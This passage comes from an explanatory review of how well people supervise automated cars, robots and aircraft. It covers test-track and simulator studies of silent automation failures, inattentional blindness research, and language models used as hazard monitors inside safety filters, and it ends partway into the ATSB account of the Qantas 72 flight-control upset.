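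The researchers told the drivers to supervise at all times and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They also gave examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers got this information in written instructions, and the other 60 got it in classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received a reminder. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

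After 30 minutes without incident, the Volvo came over a crest, and either an inflatable car or a garbage bag came into view on the road about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it when it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The type of object made little difference, as 8 of 30 drivers (27%) hit the car and 13 of 46 (28%) hit the bag. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel also made little difference, as 9 of the 30 who had to hold it (30%) crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not (26%). With a sample of this size, the true crash rate for such drivers could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

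The other 55 drivers avoided an object that the automation would have hit every time, so human override added a lot of protection. But the drivers were helped by reminders that kept their eyes on the road, and the researchers had already told them about this kind of hazard, so they were applying a known rule rather than discovering a danger.

### Waiting for the car to act

Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel and first steering movement. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Others acted too late. Of the 30 drivers who encountered the inflatable car, eight hit it and only one didn't steer, so at least seven of the eight crashed despite steering.

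Pipkorn and colleagues cite a follow-up in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Of the same drivers, 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

After the event, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers began to steer later, 1.1 seconds before reaching it compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. At 70 kilometres per hour, these times correspond to distances of about 21 and 37 metres.

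Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake lets an obstacle grow larger in view before reacting. They cite a simulator experiment in which a car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without alerting the driver. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the timings because drivers gave them already knowing whether they had crashed. A driver who has just hit a bag may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof that lower trust would have prevented the crashes.

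In another follow-up they cite, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. An unusually fixed gaze and slow responses to reminders were also warning signs. A car might therefore be able to identify some unreliable supervisors before a hazard appears, even if it cannot identify the hazard.

### Forty minutes of watching

The drivers on the test track faced one hazard. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested how detection changes over time by having people watch for repeated hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, the participants detected a much smaller share of the hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the work demanding and stressful, although the car was driving.

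A follow-up experiment asked 60 licensed drivers to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from those that had stopped dangerously and stuck out into the driver's lane. Rice University, where DeLucia works, reports that the success rate was close to 88% at best in the first ten minutes, so even then drivers missed about one hazard in eight. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the whole drive.

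A miss in this task could mean that the driver did not see a vehicle or misjudged its position. Either way, the participants' performance did not stay steady, even though they knew exactly what to look for.

Researchers emphasise different causes. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe how monotonous motorway driving with automation gives people so little to do that their vigilance declines. Greenlee and colleagues' participants, however, reported a high workload. Both accounts may be right, since concentrating on something dull can take effort. But they suggest different remedies. An extra task might help a bored driver, while a tired one probably needs a rest.

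Drivers may not notice that they have become worse supervisors. In a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia, people travelled about six kilometres with or without automation. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that those using automation travelled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their awareness of the situation higher than the manual drivers rated theirs. The article gives neither the reaction distances nor the number of participants, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. If the result holds up, asking supervisors whether they are still alert is a poor way to check.

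In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising with their hands off the wheel began evasive manoeuvres significantly later than people driving manually. The study found only one significant difference in when they first looked at a hazard, which the paper notes may be due to chance. As on the test track, much of the delay seems to occur between looking at the hazard and acting.

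### Late reactions and stubborn controls

Drivers may understand a problem but have too little time to solve it. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, studied a failure in which the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

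This does not necessarily contradict the test-track result. When a car drifts, the driver only has to correct a wheel they are already holding, and Pipkorn and colleagues note that people may do this by reflex. On the test track, the Volvo drove normally towards the bag, so the driver could not tell from the steering that anything was wrong.

Drivers can have even less time to react in a bend. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator supervised a car whose automation reached its limit while cornering. None kept the car out of the oncoming lane. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel.

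Many drivers can react too late even when the average reaction time is short enough. Suppose drivers have three seconds to correct a steering fault and take two seconds on average. If their reaction times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a second, about 2% react too late. With the same average and a standard deviation of one second, about 16% do.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured this variation in drivers' responses. Their simulated car developed steering errors of varying severity on a bend, and drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In some trials, drivers also had to listen for particular letters and count them. Both the severity of the error and the counting task affected how quickly drivers responded and how much their responses varied. The researchers used these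 results to build a statistical model, which predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

The forensic study also tested whether people could override a false intervention. An automatic emergency braking system, a kind of safety filter, braked for no reason. Drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to. The researchers had given 16 of the participants the kind of explanation found in car manuals. Since only seven people succeeded, at least nine of these 16 failed. Pressing the accelerator while the car is braking hard is unnatural, and a manual may not be enough to teach it.

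Sharing the steering might reduce the delay. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people supervise a simulated car that failed to detect a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at once, each sensing the other's force. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough and took it back after the driver let go. Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations.

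Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured reactions. With shared steering, they counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's. A driver who was only holding the wheel steady might oppose a sudden turn before noticing the motorcyclist. But the car also kept a larger safety margin with shared steering, measured as the time left before a collision, and that result does not depend on when a reaction began. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of being in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Like the Macquarie result, this suggests that drivers' confidence is a poor guide to their performance.

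### Showing drivers what the car perceives

If drivers crash because they wrongly expect the car to act, showing them what the car has detected and its planned path might help. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw the planned path as a green line on the road, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a silent failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight through it.

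Unlike a remote operator whose screen shows only modelled objects, these drivers could see the road behind the boxes, so they could in principle spot a pedestrian who had no box. They still had to notice that the box was missing, without an alarm, while the car was moving.

Each driver experienced six failures, three with hazards in plain view, such as roadworks, and three with hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Half the drivers drove in daylight and half at night. The reported takeover results cover 218 of the 288 failures. Drivers took over in 186 of these, or 85%, and did nothing in the other 32.

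Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so the 85% figure does not show how many crashes the drivers would have prevented. On average, drivers acted only 1.1 seconds before the end of the event, and the experiment did not test whether their steering or braking would have been enough.

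The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. But with only 12 drivers per display, the study had just a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the displays may still have an effect. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers were significantly less likely to take over at night or when the hazard was hidden at first. They also acted 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones.

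Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. All three were associated with higher ratings of situation awareness (the driver's grasp of what was happening), and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. The boxes gave the largest increase. Showing the boxes with the path was less effective than showing them alone, perhaps because the view became cluttered.

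The indirect effect depends on awareness ratings that drivers gave after each failure, so a successful takeover could itself have raised a driver's rating. In the Macquarie study, automation raised people's ratings of their awareness but slowed their reactions. A more convincing test would measure awareness during the drive, for example by tracking whether drivers looked at the hazard that had no box.

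The displays that included the planned path also increased drivers' trust in the car. That may be welcome when the automation is working, but in a silent failure, trust could make drivers wait longer to take over, as it may have done on the test track. However, Wang and colleagues did not find that greater trust reduced takeovers.

### Driving with an automatic backup

Another option is for the person to drive and the machine to step in. The psychologists who wrote the Fitts list preferred this division of work for air traffic control. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) used a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology to compare it with having the person supervise the automation.

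Researchers randomly assigned 91 students to seven groups and excluded two students from the analysis. Two groups supervised an automated car, one with a hand on the wheel and the other with both hands off. Four groups drove themselves with an automatic backup, and the last drove without any automation. Everyone also had to remember numbers that appeared on a laptop beside them. Each drive lasted less than three minutes and included two hazards that the automation could not detect. At the automated car's speed, the first hazard, a fallen tree, was visible for about five seconds, and the second, a stalled motorcycle, for about two.

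The supervising students did not respond in 16 of 52 encounters with a hazard, or 31%. When they met the tree, 10 of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 with a hand on it. A minute later, only two in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle, although they had less time. The hands-off group probably expected another failure because of the collision with the tree.

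The students with a backup seemed much more alert. The researchers recorded a student as not noticing the hazard or not trying to avoid it in only 3 of 102 possible encounters. But they judged this by watching the students, whereas they checked steering and braking data for the supervising groups, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The students with a backup had 45 collisions. In 19 of these, they were trying to avoid the hazard but could not regain control from the automation. About half of the students with a backup did not know they had one, because the researchers had led them to believe they were driving an ordinary car. Another 18 collisions resulted from malfunctions in the experimental system. The students who drove without automation had no collisions in 24 encounters, although they had the same distracting task.

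A programming mistake made it harder for drivers to regain control. The backup took over when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road for too long. The researchers had intended to let drivers regain control after looking back at the road for two seconds, but the software required four. A student who looked up as the motorcycle appeared had about two seconds to avoid it, so the backup could keep control until after the collision.

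Cabrall and colleagues tried two versions of the backup. One took over whenever the driver was distracted, and the other only if the car also seemed about to leave the road or hit something. The second version seems to have been less safe, since 20 of 25 students hit the tree with it, compared with 10 of 26 with the first. The researchers nevertheless concluded that it avoided unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe, because time off the road and safety ratings were similar for both versions.

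The tree gives a fairer comparison than the motorcycle because the first version often slowed the car. Students using that version travelled 1,937 metres on average, while an automated car at full speed would have covered about 2,300 metres by the time the motorcycle appeared. Many of these students may never have reached the motorcycle, which would also make the 3 in 102 figure look better than it should.

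These results support keeping people active, but they do not show that this backup was safer than supervision. With the backup, the students could notice hazards but often could not act on them. In shield terms, the machine took control because its model classified the driver as unsafe, and it kept control because the same model contained neither the tree nor the motorcycle. A backup that gave way as soon as the driver steered firmly might avoid this, but it would also let a startled driver override it wrongly.

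### Why real failure rates could differ

Failures are far more common in these experiments than on most roads. George and colleagues staged one in every automated drive and warned participants that the system might make mistakes. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' study had a practice failure before the six test failures. These conditions probably made people more alert, as the second hazard in the Delft study suggests. Drivers who experienced one failure a year would have less reason to watch for the next.

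The frequent hazards in the vigilance studies may have tired participants more than a normal drive would, because they had to keep making difficult judgements for 40 minutes. Their detection rates are therefore better evidence that watching becomes harder with time than of how many hazards drivers miss on real roads.

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after months of use. Drivers might learn where their automation is weak, especially if it makes small, harmless mistakes. Cabrall and colleagues point out that the automation in their study worked perfectly until it failed suddenly, which gave participants no chance to learn this way. But drivers whose car has handled every obstacle for a year may trust it even more than people do after 30 minutes on a test track.

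The participants were also ordinary drivers, many of them young. Downes contrasts them with pilots, who train extensively for new automation and may have several minutes to diagnose a problem. Classroom lessons on the system's limits did not stop drivers from crashing on the test track, but such lessons differ from repeated practice in taking over. Trained test drivers might do better, and their records on public roads can help show whether they do.

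Simulated danger could make people careless, and the Delft researchers also describe their simulated car's handling as "slippery". The test track study used a real, moving car, but the obstacle was a bag or an inflatable car, and two members of the research team sat in the back seat. Some participants may have assumed that the team would not let them crash, which could have inflated the 28% crash rate, particularly if it led them to wait for the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge the lack of realism, but explain that a more realistic test would raise ethical problems because people could get hurt.

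## Tests of common-sense knowledge in people and AI models

In an example from *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), somebody asks a household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's shield tracks the arm, the lamp and the pitcher, and forbids the arm to touch the pitcher. The arm can lift the lamp without going near the pitcher, so the shield permits the move, and the cord pulls the pitcher onto the floor.

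A person who had never seen this arrangement would probably free the cord first. They know that cords go taut, glass breaks and things near an edge fall off, and they can combine these facts on the spot. People can use their general knowledge of objects, causes and other people's intentions to infer a danger that nobody has listed, whereas a shield has only the variables its designers gave it. This is the best argument for keeping a person as a backup to a shield. It assumes that people apply this knowledge when it matters, and that machines don't have it.

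### What familiar cues are worth

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on general knowledge by altering a video game they had built so that this knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, a small figure has to fetch a key and reach a door, using ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. Players could use the arrow keys but were not told the goal. The altered versions changed how things looked but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

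| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading appearances, such as a monster that looks like a coin | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
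| No useful cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. In the version with no useful cues, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

A reinforcement-learning agent started without this knowledge. On a smaller game, it needed about 4 million actions to finish, compared with about 3,000 for people. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the agent, which slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

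General knowledge clearly saves people a lot of time, but the evidence that it keeps them safe is weaker. Dividing the average deaths by the average minutes gives 1.8 deaths a minute in the original game and 1.9 to 2.6 in the altered versions in the table, so most of the extra deaths seem to come from the extra time people spent finding their way. Even with every cue, players died about three times before they finished. A death only restarted the game, so they had little reason to be careful.

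Common-sense knowledge can also mislead people. The players who met monsters disguised as coins had good reason to approach them, just as a person has good reason to think a clean pane of glass is open air. In another of the researchers' games, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across hidden prizes first.

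### When the physics changes

In the video game Angry Birds, players launch birds from a slingshot at pigs, which are often behind blocks. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of a research version of the game partway through to test whether people and programs would notice. The eight changes included upside-down gravity, a fan that blew objects sideways and round wooden blocks that became magnetic. The 47 human participants, none of them experienced players, played one to four normal levels and then four altered ones. After each level, they reported whether they had noticed anything new.

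People detected the change, with no earlier false alarm, in 96% of trials, usually in the first altered level. The best program tested for detection did so in about 45%. These programs monitored only their own success rate, so they were a weak comparison even in 2023. People also adapted quickly, passing 92% of the last two levels when gravity was upside down. The learning programs passed almost none because their aiming software still assumed normal gravity.

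The participants had an easier job than a drone's supervisor. The question after every level reminded them to look for changes, and they could answer it after shooting a bird and watching it go astray. A supervisor may have to recognise a hazard before seeing how it affects the drone. People were slower to notice changes that were invisible until something moved. For instance, they detected a stronger upward air current in 90% of trials.

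Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, studied changes of this kind in more detail. Twenty players first got used to the normal game, then played 15 altered levels once each. Everything looked the same, but pigs fell more slowly, wood bounced more or stone was harder to destroy. The researchers had calculated beforehand how hard each change would be to detect. Part of the calculation was:

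share of uninformative targets = (N − n) / N

N is the number of objects a bird can reach, and n is the number that would reveal the change if the bird hit them. If a bird can reach eight objects, and hitting two of them would make a pig fall, the share is 0.75.

Every player noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, but nobody did in the hard ones. The players had the same knowledge in both, but in the hard levels they saw too little evidence to apply it to. A person who sees too little can be unable to distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, just as a shield's abstraction can represent both as the same state.

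### Missing what is in plain view

People also overlook visible things when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, people count how often players in white shirts pass a ball in a video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and many similar results. In a simulated traffic stop, for example, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard.

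People can miss hazards even when they are looking for danger. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw a photograph of a road for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing close to it. The first figure is fairly encouraging, since 90% noticed the more urgent hazard in a very brief look. Drivers on a real road have longer to look, but they must also respond to what they notice, and some of the test-track drivers looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it.

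What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. Hults and colleagues report that people tracking black shapes and ignoring white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. A supervisor watching for cars and pedestrians might therefore notice a cyclist more readily than a hanging cable, though the shape experiments do not test this directly.

Experience sometimes helps. The experienced police officers did better than the trainees, and when researchers hid a small gorilla in lung scans, 4 of 24 radiologists noticed it and none of the novices did. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where experts did worse. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare pairs of prints, and put a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, 6 of 20 analysts and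 4 of 20 novices noticed it, not a significant difference. When it covered most of the print, 2 of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices.

The analysts worked carefully, spending about twice as long as the novices on the last pair, and they matched 93% of pairs correctly across the whole test, compared with the novices' 69%. The large gorilla looked like thickened ridges, which analysts learn to ignore because people press with different force when they leave a print. A drone supervisor who has learned to ignore reflections might overlook a window for the same reason. However, the groups were small, and the difference in noticing the gorilla was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned it before any follow-up question.

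Another study in the review comes close to comparing warned and unwarned observers. Neuroradiologists reading scans routinely found lesions in 39 of 60 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 92% of the patients. Radiologists already know that lesions occur, so the gap could be wider for a hazard that an observer has never considered.

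Employers probably cannot solve this by hiring better observers. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. They suggest adding a second reviewer with different expectations. According to *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness*, people also tend to overestimate how likely they are to notice such things. Designers may therefore expect too much of a human backup.

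These experiments usually give people an absorbing task, such as counting passes. A supervisor with nothing else to do may be less prone to this kind of blindness but more prone to boredom. A remote operator who is helping one vehicle while another approaches a hazard is in much the same position as someone counting passes.

### Language models as hazard monitors

Software can run the same check on every camera image without losing attention as a bored person might. Until recently, it had little general knowledge to draw on. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including a great deal about which things burn, break, fall or bite.

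Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, used a large language model to monitor for hazards. Two real mistakes by Tesla cars prompted the work. One car reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and another reacted to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In both cases the car's software identified the object correctly but not what it meant in its surroundings.

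Their monitor used a language model with no specific training for the task. Twice a second, an object detector turned the view from a simulated car into a list of short descriptions, such as a traffic light on a truck. A program inserted the list into a prompt that asked the model to consider whether anything in the scene could make the car behave unsafely. The model reasoned through the objects and classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

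The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies, which included an elephant and an aeroplane in the next lane. Two conventional detectors, which look for uncertain or visually unusual inputs, caught 30% and 48%. But the monitor raised false alarms in 22% of normal observations, and in 46% of those from ordinary drives past working traffic lights. At two observations a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds on average, so a car that handed control to a person each time would be unusable.

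Most of the errors came from the descriptions. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false-alarm rate fell to 8%, which still meant a false alarm about every six seconds. The scoring was also generous, since an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any time while it was visible, even if that was too late to act.

The object detector also needed a vocabulary, so the researchers wrote a long list of objects and phrases, such as "near the road", for it to match against the image. The detector might misdescribe or miss an object that wasn't on the list, so it now depended on a list written in advance, as the shield had before. But a general vocabulary is much easier to write than a list of hazards, because the language model works out which combinations are dangerous.

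The monitor flagged only 9% of the detector's errors. One conventional method flagged 80% but also raised many false alarms. The two kinds of monitor would therefore work better together than separately.

### Time for a slow answer

A warning has to arrive before the crash to be useful, so Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used a fast detector to decide when to consult a slow one.

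The fast detector converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers called an embedding, in which similar meanings have similar numbers. It compares this with embeddings stored from the machine's ordinary operation:

anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any stored scene)

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes did not trigger it. For example, if 95% of ordinary scenes have a match with a similarity above 0.8, a scene whose best match is 0.6 triggers the alarm. A larger language model, not the detector, then judges whether the scene is dangerous, and can let the drone continue or choose a fallback such as landing in a field.

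While the language model is choosing a landing area, the drone must remain able to reach all the available ones. Its controller therefore continually plans a route to each area and makes all the routes identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and then takes the route to the area the language model selects. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches that area within a fixed time and stays within its limits on motion, provided that the answer arrives within K steps and the model of the drone's motion is correct.

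This arrangement adds a language model's common sense to a safety filter without giving the model direct control. Engineers define the landing areas and the limits on motion, and the model only selects among options that the controller has already checked. The model can still choose badly, such as by landing the drone in a field where children are playing or letting it continue towards a burning roof.

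In a test using written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it called for one in 65% of the dangerous anomalies and 6% of the harmless ones. Reasoning also made it slower. In the hardware tests, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer with reasoning, while the fast detector's language model took about 0.03 seconds.

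In simulation, the drone reached the area chosen by the language model in all 500 scenarios, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the delay. That result assumed the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. At its simulated speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the drone would travel less than 4 metres in that time, but 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models and computers will have different delays, but the controller will still need a reliable upper limit on the delay.

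### Unfamiliar puzzles

These monitors used language models that are now several generations old. ARC-AGI-3 provides more recent evidence on how models handle unfamiliar situations. It is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

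By November 2026, AI models appeared to have an ability that had seemed unique to people in the spring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard set-up.

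The puzzles are more like the version of Dubey and colleagues' game without familiar cues than like a street. They test whether a player can learn new rules by trial and error, and a wrong move does no physical harm. A drone cannot safely learn about glass by flying into it. The player also knows that there is a puzzle to solve, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a flight is no longer ordinary.

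Puzzle scores also don't measure what matters most for a hazard monitor, such as how often a model would raise a false alarm during 1,000 hours of normal driving and whether it would answer before the car had to brake. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap between set-ups is another reason for caution, because a model inside a robot would have yet another set-up, with the robot's cameras and time limits.

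Even so, one can no longer claim that only people can reason about situations a system's designers did not anticipate. The case for a human override now needs a more specific basis, such as the person having a separate view of the scene, or evidence that people make fewer mistakes than a current model on the same hazards. None of these experiments compares people with a current model in this way.

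### From a recognised danger to a constraint

A robot arm's safety filter can enforce only conditions that it can check against a proposed movement. When the system recognises a danger, some part of it must therefore translate that danger into such a condition before the filter can act. Tsai and colleagues treat this translation as a point where protection can fail. Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments of its own.

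The lamp shows what it involves. First, a vision model has to see that the cord passes through the pitcher's handle. It then has to infer that moving the lamp too far will pull the pitcher over, and estimate how much slack the cord has. If there are 20 centimetres of slack, the constraint could be:

distance the lamp moves ≤ 20 cm

The filter can check this before every movement. But if the model estimates the slack at 30 centimetres when it is really less than 25, the filter will permit a movement of 25 centimetres, and the pitcher will fall even though the robot obeyed the constraint. The shield is also vulnerable to wrong numbers, but here a vision model produces the number in a few seconds and no engineer reviews it.

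Recent systems can apply some common-sense knowledge on real robots. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2025 safety filter that restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it was carrying a dry sponge or a cup of water. In a kitchen, the same approach blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. CORE, a 2026 system for mobile robots, infers safety rules from camera images, works out where they apply and keeps the robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

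That pattern suggests that enforcement is now the easier half of the problem, at least for a slow robot and a simple boundary. In their survey of robotics in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the related point that recognising an object and selecting a feasible action are separate requirements. They add that the world keeps changing while a robot computes, so a correct decision can be out of date by the time the robot acts on it.

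If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it look from another angle or ask the user. Otherwise it should leave the lamp alone or follow a constraint that is safe in either case. Shields use the same cautious rule when the machine's state is uncertain, but here the uncertainty is about how two objects are connected, which a conventional shield would not represent.

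A gesture is harder to translate than a cord. A model might well recognise that a firefighter's crossed arms mean "don't land", but the filter also needs to be told which area the prohibition covers, when it ends and who can lift it. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should not give the same authority to a homeowner's rule, a guest's request, a warning label and its own model's inference. For the drone, this could mean that anybody's gesture is enough to postpone a landing, but not to make the drone land somewhere else.

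Designers could also let the language model add constraints but never remove them. A mistaken inference would then usually cause only a delay. This works only where stopping is safe, and in Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations the misread signs and lights made the car stop in the middle of junctions and on a motorway. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop but tilted the water by only 5 degrees. Choosing the right way to stop therefore depends on recognising the robot's load early enough to allow for the longer stop.

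Some dangers don't appear in an image. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot handing somebody a glass that is dangerously hot but looks almost the same as a cold one. A better vision model would not help much, but a temperature sensor would, and so would a person who had seen the glass come out of the oven.

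## Aviation accident reports: sensor faults and limits of protection systems

Airliners have had automatic protections for decades, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what happened when one went wrong, often to the second. On the Airbus A330, computers turn the pilots' sidestick inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains that the computers also enforce a flight envelope, a set of limits on speed, pitch, roll and structural load. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the computers move the control surfaces to keep it from exceeding that limit.

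An airliner's flight envelope corresponds to a shield's safe region, and its envelope protection replaces unsafe commands much as a post-shield does. Both systems apply fixed rules to sensor readings, but envelope protection often restrains a pilot rather than a learning program. If a sensor gives a false reading, a pilot who is flying correctly may have to counteract the protection or find a way to switch it off.

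Most of the accidents and incidents below began with a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Above a critical angle, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose corrects this, so a computer that receives a falsely high reading may push the nose down in level flight. The A330, like most aircraft, does not show its pilots the angle of attack, so they cannot check the reading directly.

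### Qantas 72: two seconds without control

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of the A330's three air data units began sending false values to the flight control computers. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. It sometimes reported an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was a little over 2.

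The computers had a defence against bad readings. They normally used the average of the first two sensors, and compared all three. If the first or second strayed too far from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore did no harm. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next readings without making the usual comparison. A second spike at that moment went straight into the average:

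(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°

This was high enough to trigger two protective mechanisms at once. Together they moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, 10 degrees nose-down.

The crew already knew something was wrong. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier, and false stall and overspeed warnings had followed. The captain noticed that airspeed and altitude were fluctuating on his display but not on the others, so he flew by the others and sent for the first officer, who was on a break. No cockpit message suggested a problem with the flight controls.

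Then the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain, Sullivan, pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. "I was basically a passenger at that point," he told AIN (2017), an aviation news service. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain began returning it to its assigned height.

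A second, gentler pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first, and Airbus's simulations indicate that the captain's stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. By then the computers' internal cross-checks had found several disagreements, and the system switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. The switch disabled one of the two mechanisms that had pushed the nose down. The crew had not ordered the change and believed the aircraft was in a different mode with no protections.

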